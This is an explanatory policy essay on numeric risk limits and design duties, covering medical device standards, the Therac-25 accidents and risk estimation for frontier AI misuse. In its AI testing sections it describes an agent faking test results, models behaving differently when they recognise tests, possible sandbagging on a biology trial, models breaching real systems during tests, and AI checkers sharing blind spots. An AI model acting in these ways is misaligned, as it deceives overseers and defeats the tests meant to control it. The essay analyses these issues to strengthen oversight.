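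The 2012 European edition of the standard included annexes listing seven differences between the standard and the law. According to these annexes, manufacturers had to reduce every risk, even one that already met their criteria, and could not take economic considerations into account or count a warning as reducing the residual risk. Taken literally, these requirements set no point at which designers could stop adding protections, since almost any device could have one more sensor.

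The 2017 regulation specified where the duty to reduce risk as far as possible ends. It defines the duty as reducing risk "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", and the definition does not mention cost.

Suppose the pump's risk of a fatal bubble is now only one in 100 million treatments, and a second sensor would halve it. The sensor costs €100 per pump. Over 10,000 pumps and 10 million treatments, the company would spend €1 million to prevent 0.05 expected deaths, or €20 million per death prevented. The answer depends on the test:

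| Test | Must the company add the sensor? |
|---|---|
| The company's own limit of one in a million | No, because the risk is already 100 times lower |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Probably not, because the cost is so high compared with the benefit |
| The EU duty, read literally | Yes, unless the sensor would worsen the balance of benefit and risk |

The exception in the last row can matter a great deal. *Functional safety*, an article by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, warns that extra components can make a system less safe. A device with two sensors may shut down more often because the sensors disagree, and this may harm patients. Suppose false alarms from the second sensor interrupt one treatment in 10,000, and one interruption in 1,000 is fatal. That adds a risk of death of one in 10 million per treatment, which is 20 times the risk that the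 sensor removes, so the EU duty would not require the sensor.

Cost can still influence the result indirectly. Under Annex I, manufacturers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a recital in the European Union's separate regulation on diagnostic tests applies the same idea to reducing risk as far as possible. If every good pump on the market has one sensor, a manufacturer can argue that one sensor is the state of the art, even though cost may be the reason the industry uses only one. A company could also argue that a more expensive pump would reach fewer patients. That argument is weaker because it extends the benefit-risk ratio beyond the patients who use a device to those who never get one.

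In practice, the EU duty may lead to much the same designs as the British one, since HSE inspectors also start from good practice. The two duties differ most for a company that rejects a safer design only because of its price. British law gives that company a defence if the cost is grossly disproportionate, but the wording of the EU regulation does not.

### Software that may fail

Step 3 of the ISO 14971 process requires manufacturers to estimate a probability, which is hard to do for a programming error. The first edition of the software standard IEC 62304, published in 2006, therefore required them to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail. It then required more development work for software whose failure could cause greater harm, much as regulators do for aircraft software.

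Some reviewers applied the 100% figure to the whole risk analysis. The Johner Institute objects that this makes the risk from almost any stand-alone program look unacceptable. A program that displays drug doses would be assumed to show the wrong dose every time, and only the chance that someone notices the mistake or that the patient tolerates it could lower the calculated risk. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, said that the assumption was for "the safety classification only".

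The current text, which includes an amendment from 2015, makes this clear. Manufacturers must still assume that the software will fail when they choose its safety class, but they may use a more realistic probability elsewhere. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) defines the classes as follows:

| Class | What the software could contribute to, after counting safeguards outside it |
|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or none with an unacceptable risk |
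| B | An unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

A manufacturer can move its software from class C to class A by adding a safeguard outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the pump's flow, but not by arguing that the program hardly ever fails. This gives the manufacturer a good reason to add protection that does not depend on the code. The duties attached to each class do not depend on severity alone, however, because the manufacturer uses its own risk criteria to decide whether the valve is good enough.

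Stand-alone software is harder to protect with external safeguards. The Johner Institute thinks such safeguards do not work for it, but the IEC counts healthcare procedures, such as a doctor checking the result, as external safeguards. When a doctor's check is counted, the software's classification depends on the doctor catching mistakes.

For the rest of the risk analysis, the Johner Institute suggests that a manufacturer who follows good development practice and tests nearly all the code should be able to assume a failure probability of at most one in 100 per use. Good practice alone cannot establish that figure, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave about aircraft software. But the figure is modest enough to test, since by the 3/n rule about 300 independent, realistic uses without a failure would support it.

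The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The higher level would cover both B and C, so software that could cause a minor injury would be in the same level as software that could kill. The Johner Institute reports that members of a German standards committee have discussed letting manufacturers restore the old distinction in their own development plans.

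### The single-fault rule

IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to remain safe after a "single fault", which means that one safeguard has failed or one abnormal condition is present. For example, an insulating layer might break down, or a temperature sensor might stop working. The IEC clarified in 2021 that the fault can be in anything from a resistor to a complete computer subsystem.

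The rule requires that equipment is safe after a single fault "or the risk remains acceptable". It resembles aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures, but it allows exceptions based on probability. Intertek's *Single Fault Condition* (2011), a test laboratory's explanation of the clause, states that a device may rely on one safeguard if the safeguard's probability of failure is negligible.

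The standard is stricter about poorly understood faults. Johner Institute advises manufacturers to treat a fault as part of normal operation if it is likely, if they cannot detect it, or if they cannot estimate its probability. The device must then be safe even when another fault occurs alongside it. Requiring more protection when a probability is unknown is sensible, and it also removes an incentive to leave a difficult risk out of the calculation.

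Under the EU regulation, manufacturers of software and most powered devices must take appropriate measures to eliminate the risks resulting from a single fault or reduce them as far as possible. Unlike the IEC standard, the regulation has no explicit exception for faults whose risk is already acceptable.

The 2005 text of IEC 60601-1, with amendments from 2012 and 2020, was still the current version in the collection that IEC (2025) published in December. The comment period for part of a fourth edition ended in March 2026, and the testing company UL expects the new edition to address AI and cybersecurity.

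### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government documents.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In X-ray mode it needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because a metal target and filter on a turntable absorbed much of the energy. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the concentrated beam. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL left out many of them and relied on software that one programmer had written over several years.

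AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and of it selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis explicitly excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and apparently counted only hardware faults and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

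The testing could not have supported such figures. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the program had never failed in that time, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that it failed less than about once per 900 hours.

The first patient probably received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but four more overdoses followed.

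AECL had lowered the estimated risk, p in Ord and colleagues' formula, without dealing with the chance that the analysis was wrong or the harm that would follow if it was. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had proposed a separate device to check the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. The device would have protected patients from some software errors as well as from a bad switch, but AECL did not install it until after the later accidents.

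The last accident shows how a programming error can invalidate a probability estimate based on hardware. While an operator set up a treatment, the software repeatedly ran a routine that added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator who pressed "set" at a random moment therefore had about a 1 in 256 chance of doing so when the check was skipped. If the turntable was also in the wrong position, the machine could fire the full beam.

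The strongest evidence that the missing interlocks mattered comes from the older Therac-20, which had the same software error that contributed to two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences of the error, which injured nobody there. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is unusually close to a test of one assurance duty.

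The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually decided that software alone could not ensure safe operation and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that would stop the beam after a single unsafe pulse, whatever the cause. Outside inspectors later found no errors in the code for two critical functions, but the code was too complex for them to be confident that it had none, so AECL fitted independent interlocks for those functions too.

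AECL's later analysis assigned the same failure rate to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to assuming that every part of a car fails at the same rate. They still consider the analysis useful for identifying which combinations of failures could hurt someone and which mattered most.

Today's rules would make such a design much harder to approve, but not all of them would rule it out. IEC 62304 would probably put the software in class C, which requires careful development but not an interlock. IEC 60601-1 would treat the computer as one component that might fail, but a reviewer who accepted the four-in-a-billion figure could conclude that the risk "remains acceptable". The EU's single-fault duty is the strongest basis for requiring an interlock, because a practical and well-known one already existed.

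An interlock also has to be independent. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. One programming error could then disable both the main system and its backup, a common-cause failure.

### Devices that use AI

Manufacturers can measure the error rate of a trained model that reads medical scans, as they can for models in aircraft. But whether an error harms the patient often depends on what a doctor does.

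Suppose a model misses 5% of cancers, and doctors who also examine the scans find 80% of the cancers it misses. Together they miss 1%. If the doctors come to trust the model and find only half of its misses, the combined miss rate rises to 2.5%, although the model has not changed. A warning to check every scan would come last in the EU's order of controls. A better design might have the doctor record an opinion before seeing the model's answer.

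In 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body, and its British counterpart published a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guide keeps the standard's process and adds hazards to look for, including biased data, users who trust the model too much, and models that change after release. It does not set an acceptable error rate, so manufacturers still choose their own limits.

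Changes to a model create a further problem, because a regulator's approval applies to the version it reviewed. Under a law Congress passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

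The plan works as a limit and a duty together. Each new version has to meet stated performance criteria, and the company has to follow the approved method for testing it. The limit applies to the model's performance rather than to harm, which makes it easier to check, but much depends on how the company writes it:

- An average can hide a decline. If the old model missed 5% of cancers in every group, a new one could miss 3% in nine tenths of patients and 12% in the rest. Its average would improve to 3.9% while the smaller group became much worse off.
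- Small losses can add up. If each version may detect one percentage point fewer cancers than the last, five updates could lower detection from 95% to 90%. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should provide throughout a product's life. It recommends that they describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. Monitoring matters because a model's error rate can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

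The FDA backs this guidance with a binding rule on how companies run their operations, the new Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, the regulation brought US requirements into line with the international standard ISO 13485. It covers areas such as design controls, records, complaints and corrections. Most of these are assurance duties, since a company must investigate complaints even if it estimates that its device is safe. AECL had no proper system for following up reports of suspected accidents, and after the first overdose its engineers told the hospital's physicist that the suspected malfunction was impossible.

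The international software standard may add little that is binding for AI. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the draft second edition puts its guidance on AI in an annex that creates no new mandatory requirements.

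## Can the risks of frontier AI be estimated well enough for a numeric limit?

A regulator can ask the maker of a medical AI how often it misses a cancer, because the task stays the same and doctors know what harm a miss does. Frontier models do thousands of different tasks, and the harms that worry governments most, such as a deliberately started epidemic, have few or no precedents. Setting a numeric risk limit for these models requires estimates of both the risk society will accept and the risk a model adds. Researchers have proposed ways to find both, but the second is much harder to estimate.

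### How strict should a limit be, and who should set it?

Koessler and colleagues favour limits stated in deaths or money because those are the harms the public cares about. A common unit also makes different dangers comparable. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Having to fix a limit in advance also prevents the company from seeing its own estimate first and then deciding that the risk is acceptable.

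Whoever writes the limit must make choices that can change the result. Measuring risk over 12 months fits the business year but leaves out a weapon that takes three years to build. For existing dangers such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes, which must be measured against a baseline. If a company may include its competitors' expected models in that baseline, its own model will appear to add little. Every company could then release a dangerous model by arguing that the others were about to do the same.

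Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the regulator a larger role. Most of them, including Siméon Campos, work at the research organisation SaferAI. In the scheme they sketch, developers model the risks of their systems and independent experts audit the work. Before certifying a system for use, the regulator compares the results with a tolerance it has set in advance. Unlike the rules for medical devices, this scheme takes the choice of limit away from the company that profits from the release. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of the tolerance to policymakers.

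Regulators could borrow a risk limit from another industry. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation, lists dozens of candidates. A US standard for hospital buildings aims to keep the yearly chance of sudden, widespread structural failure to about one in 10 million. US rocket rules allow a risk of one in a million per launch to the most exposed member of the public. The argument for borrowing is that people should not accept a higher chance of mass death from AI than of one building collapsing.

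That is a good reason for a strict limit, but it doesn't tell us which number to choose. In the same compilation, the yearly figure for a large radioactive release from a reactor is one in 100,000 in the United States and one in 10 million in France. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from each other. The shipping industry did try to weigh risk against benefit, using company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

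Risk limits borrowed from other industries also apply to a particular unit, such as one building or one launch. Suppose a country would accept one chance in 10,000 per year of a catastrophe from AI, and companies there offer 50 frontier models. If the risk is divided equally, each model is allowed one chance in 500,000 per year, and that share shrinks with every new release.

### How is an estimate made?

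Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, adapted probabilistic risk assessment to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, meaning an attacker, a target and a method. In one, a criminal gang locks a small company's files and demands a ransom.
2. Break the risk into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is a product of smaller ones, such as the chance of getting into the network and the chance of spreading through it.
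3. Estimate each quantity for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics and case studies.
4. Pick tests that indicate the relevant abilities. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a test task of a given difficulty. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again, a method known as a Delphi study.
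6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and calculates the yearly loss. After many repetitions, it has a distribution of possible losses.

The fifth step is the weakest. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts agreed reasonably well about probabilities but much less about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

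Because experts were scarce, the researchers had an AI model simulate five invented experts and used its answers for the other eight scenarios. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The choice between human and simulated experts could therefore determine whether a system met a limit.

The simulated experts' estimates also made the AI of late 2025 appear, strangely, to reduce the expected damage in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut out rare but very expensive attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

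### A worked estimate for cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) presents a newer model of cyber risk. For each type of attack, the model multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. It does this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

Suppose a type of fraud has a million attempts a year, a 1% success rate and a loss of $20,000 per success. Victims lose $200 million a year. If AI increases attempts by 10% and the success rate to 1.2%, annual losses become 1,100,000 × 0.012 × $20,000, or $264 million, so AI adds $64 million a year.

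Anterola and colleagues did this for ten types of attack, assuming the public had access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. They estimated the added harm at $67.9 billion a year. About $49.7 billion came from less skilled attackers, through phishing, email fraud and common malware, and the rest from more capable groups.

The total scales with the baseline for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which is $500 billion with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This uncertainty alone gives the total a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. The other inputs, including how much AI increases attacks, are the researchers' own judgements. They have not yet run a simulation to combine the uncertainties. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented three quarters of the added harm from the less skilled attackers,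 the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The probability of success is especially uncertain. Multiplying the step probabilities that Murray's group estimated for ransomware gives 8.4%, and varying two uncertain steps moves this between about 5% and 12%. For the headline total, Anterola and colleagues instead relied on a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, a rate about seven times as high as 8.4%. Neither figure was measured in attacks on real companies.

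Even so, the model supports the fairly firm conclusion that unrestricted public access would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year. Anterola and colleagues compare their total with that round figure, which is adapted from US state laws. Using the lowest baseline and leaving out all the harm from less skilled attackers still gives about $3.7 billion. The judgements about AI's effect would also have to be nearly four times too high for the total to fall below $1 billion.

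The model can't show that a more restricted release would be safe. To stay below $1 billion, a company giving access only to vetted customers would have to cut attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, because they had no measurements showing that any company's safeguards achieve it.

### What about biological weapons?

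There is far less data on biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that one person or a very small group would make a virus and start an epidemic. The model combines six quantities, from the number of people with suitable training to the number of deaths. In the main AI scenario, a future system enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Righetti assumed no new safeguards.

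| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

With AI, the top of the range is more than 80 times the bottom, and the bottom equals the central estimate without AI. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

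A separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about the risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. All three sets of estimates imply that AI would multiply the risk by five to seven. Their agreement is some evidence for that range, but they may not be fully independent, because experts in a small field read the same research and Righetti had already used data from a forecasting survey.

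Anterola and colleagues declined to calculate a total for biological risk because they found no usable record of how often people attempt sophisticated attacks, how often those attacks succeed or how many people they kill. Without such a record, more interviews can clarify the experts' opinions but can't show whether those opinions are right.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over five years. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe (more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2030 even with efforts to reduce the risk, and a more than 20% chance without them.

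If those answers are even roughly right, the risk from AI already exceeds any limit that a regulator might borrow from buildings or reactors. But the 12% would be of little use to a regulator deciding about one model, because it covers every developer and wasn't derived through separate steps that an auditor could check.

### Test failures, capabilities and harm

People often use three different quantities as if they all measured risk. The first is the rate at which a model fails in tests. If an AI agent cheats on eight of 1,000 test tasks, for example by faking a result, its failure rate is 0.8%. The second is a capability score, which measures what a model can do. The third is the probability of harm, which depends on what then happens in the world.

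| Quantity | Example | What else a regulator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in tests | Cheating on 8 of 1,000 test tasks (invented) | How often the model cheats in real work, and what damage that does |
| Capability score | A complete simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Who would use the ability, against whom, and how well the targets would defend themselves |
| Probability of harm | A 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic | Whether the estimate is right |

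These quantities can move in opposite directions. A model that rarely cheats could still be extremely useful to a criminal who asks it to write malware. The agent in the invented example would meet a legal requirement to keep its failure rate below 1%, but that rate does not measure how useful the agent would be to an attacker. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about capability scores, which they treat as inputs to a risk estimate.

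The scores are uncertain too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Success also depends on how much computation the testers allow. When they allowed ten times as much, performance improved by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the amount of computation as well as the score.

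### Testing a model that answers billions of requests

Suppose a model answers one billion requests a day, and testers try a million requests without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule used earlier for aircraft software, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million, which would still allow up to 3,000 serious failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the model would average less than one a year would take about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, equal to three years of the model's own traffic. A developer may release a new model much sooner than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within about six months.

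The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. Most users don't want to cause a disaster, so a random sample of ordinary requests would contain few or none from those who do. If a model's safeguards fail for one in a million randomly chosen prompts, an attacker can search for a prompt that works, reuse it and share it. The failure rate for people using that prompt may then be close to 100%. Testers can hire skilled attackers, but if those attackers don't find a working prompt, someone else still might.

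A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 requests, except in tests it recognises, where it never misbehaves. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will measure a rate of one in 100,000. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities, where a model might perform below its true ability. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models improved people's work on biological protocols. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could be chance, since the trials were small, or that the model may have recognised the trial and underperformed.

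### Estimates that go out of date

An estimate can become outdated within months as models gain new abilities. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the simulated network attack in any of ten attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded in six. In late 2025, Murray and colleagues had treated a model that could solve every Cybench task as a hypothetical future case. By July 2026, the best models solved about 93% of the tasks, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test because it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

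Analysts can update their estimates, but may not do so fast enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom worried that risk modelling and AI testing had too few resources to keep up. Most risk models describe a typical attack against a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. As criminals use AI for more of their work, researchers will also find it harder to establish a baseline of what crime would look like without it.

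### When failures share a cause

Multiplying probabilities also requires analysts to know how the events are related. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one skill determines all five, it could succeed as often as 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues consider such links likely, because an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. But a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs to check, and most current risk models assume independence. Murray and colleagues reduced the problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded.

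Shared causes matter even more once companies deploy a model. Suppose a million businesses use the same one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a serious failure. The expected number of failures is one per year. If the failures are independent, most years will have two or fewer. If a single flaw triggers all of them, nearly every year will have none, but each year carries a one-in-a-million chance of a million failures at once. A limit on expected harm would not distinguish these cases, so a regulator would need a separate limit on the probability of a mass failure. Checking that limit would mean estimating how likely a common-cause failure is, and years without an incident would be very weak evidence that it is rare enough.

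### Are rough estimates good enough?

Supporters of quantification accept most of these problems. They usually propose reporting ranges and comparing several models built on different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of the total damage but still show the same safeguard preventing the most. That may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

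A limit needs more, because somebody has to decide whether a system is above or below it. The workshop participants suggested using conservative assumptions and upper bounds to decide this. Suppose a regulator decided that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The AI in Righetti's scenario adds about 0.85 points by the central estimate and 0.5 by the reviewers' estimate, so it would exceed the limit on either. A developer whose safeguards cut the added risk tenfold would pass on either estimate, but not necessarily on an upper bound, since the top of Righetti's range is a 13% chance per year.

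Upper bounds cover only the scenarios that analysts thought of, and the workshop concluded that many current methods may produce lower bounds on the total risk instead. Using upper bounds also rewards a developer for narrowing its range of estimates, even if it has learned nothing new about the risk. In Murray's study, simulated experts gave narrower ranges than human experts, so a developer could lower its upper bound by replacing human experts with simulated ones.

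A rough estimate can therefore show more convincingly that a system breaks a limit than that it meets one. This depends partly on how strict the limit is. An estimate of one in a million that is uncertain by a factor of 100 could still show that a system meets a limit of one in 100. Nobody has published a misuse estimate nearly that low for a highly capable, openly available model. Even if someone did, the possibility that the analysis was flawed would limit how low an estimate could be credible.

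The strongest argument for quantifying risk anyway is that developers already judge how much risk to accept when they release a model. Koessler and colleagues note that a company releasing a model might be accepting, say, a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. If the company never states a figure, outsiders can't object that it is too high. Murray and colleagues add that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

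Critics can accept this and still object to a numeric limit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against rules that call for "fake low probabilities", and Koessler and colleagues agree that a limit gives companies a reason to produce them. A regulator could reduce that pressure by requiring companies to publish their estimates and assumptions without making approval depend on the result. This would reveal the judgement behind the estimates, but companies would still be free to accept a risk that the public would not.

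### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues take a middle course by advising that risk limits be used mainly to set capability thresholds. Tests of capability are less uncertain than estimates of harm, so a company or regulator can apply these thresholds more consistently from one release to the next. Experts can also debate the difficult link between capability and harm before a company has a finished model it wants to sell.

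In Righetti's work, for example, the AI scenario corresponds to two measurable results: a controlled trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza-like virus, and attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. If a regulator considers the resulting 1.0% yearly risk unacceptable, it can require stronger safeguards before a model reaches those results. It doesn't need to re-estimate the number of terrorists in the world for every release.

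Any error in the original estimate still makes the threshold wrong. If the true risk is ten times higher than Righetti thought, every model just below the threshold will be far more dangerous than the regulator intended. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to be only one input to capability thresholds, along with expert judgement and principles of safe design. They would use the limits more directly if estimates became more reliable.

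Anterola and colleagues also avoid relying on the estimate where they can. Their lowest cyber threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model completed the simulated network attack even once in a fixed number of attempts, and they would keep it even if their dollar figures proved wrong. For AI that automates AI research, they consider it infeasible to model the harm because it has no precedent. They instead propose a speed threshold, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Auditors could check this from test results, but they could not tell how much risk a model just below the threshold would pose.

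## Which design duties could bind frontier AI whatever the estimates say?

If nobody can show that a frontier model's risk is below a limit, assurance duties have to provide more of the protection. Touzet and colleagues looked for precedents in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They conclude that all five combine guarantees against particular disasters with estimates of overall risk, and that AI should do the same.

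The guarantees come from deterministic safety analysis, in which engineers choose a short list of severe accidents, make pessimistic assumptions about each, and check whether the design meets fixed criteria. The design passes or fails regardless of how likely the accidents are.

| Industry | What ignores probability | What uses probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive a fixed list of severe accidents | Estimates of core damage, releases and harm to the public |
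| Aviation | An airliner must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Limits on failures, according to severity |
| Finance | A bank must survive an imagined recession or market crash | Estimates of losses, which the bank compares with its own appetite for risk |
| Cybersecurity | Companies score known flaws by severity | Some companies estimate their yearly losses |
| Submarines | The hull must stay watertight and the boat must be able to recover from flooding | Studies of new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

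The claim is only loosely true. Nuclear power and aviation clearly pair numeric risk limits with mandatory design duties. In finance, the bank decides how much loss it will risk. In cybersecurity, a severity score imposes no duty by itself, and the survey mentions no numeric risk limit. The survey also covers only five industries, which the researchers picked, so it can't establish what every industry does.

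The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the clearest exception and perhaps the most useful precedent for AI, because it relies on duties to prevent a catastrophic harm when estimates of the risk can't be checked. Its inspectors accept only evidence they can verify, such as a pressure test or a record of where a piece of metal came from. They don't certify a submarine on the basis of probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify those.

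Touzet and colleagues also argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. None of the precedents reduces the probability of harm to zero. For example, an airliner that can climb on one engine can still crash if both fail.

A fixed list of accidents that a design must withstand does not yet work for AI. General-purpose models do too many things, and gain too many unexpected abilities, for a complete list. Models can also find ways around a rule that seemed well defined, and developers can't safely stage some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system, to test for them. But many design duties don't need a list. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures requires designers to assume that a part has failed, whatever the cause. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to the safeguards around an AI model.

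### No reliance on a single safeguard

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with that partner. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests, so Anthropic had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

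A duty to have a second safeguard protects against undiscovered flaws in the first. Such flaws are common. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in 2025, every system that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested was still open to some kind of bypass. Safeguards had improved, though, and one kind of attack that had once taken testers minutes now took several hours.

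How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether the two fail for the same reasons. Suppose each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1% × 1% of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a flaw that disables both:

- Shared failures: 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008%

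The total is about 0.108%, or roughly one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. The owner could try to improve this in several ways:

| Design | How often every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 925 |
| The same, with a third safeguard that has the same shared flaw | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two safeguards that each fail half as often, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 1,900 |
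| The original two safeguards, a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 5,000 |

Developers gain the most protection by making their safeguards more different from one another, and almost none by adding a third of the same kind. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making models behave safely and tentatively concluded that many could fail under the same conditions. One is a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, since a company in a hurry may weaken every safeguard at once.

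### Why similar models fail together

Developers often use one AI model to check another. The two may have been trained on similar text by similar methods, and so may share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. The best available checker may therefore not be independent of the model it checks.

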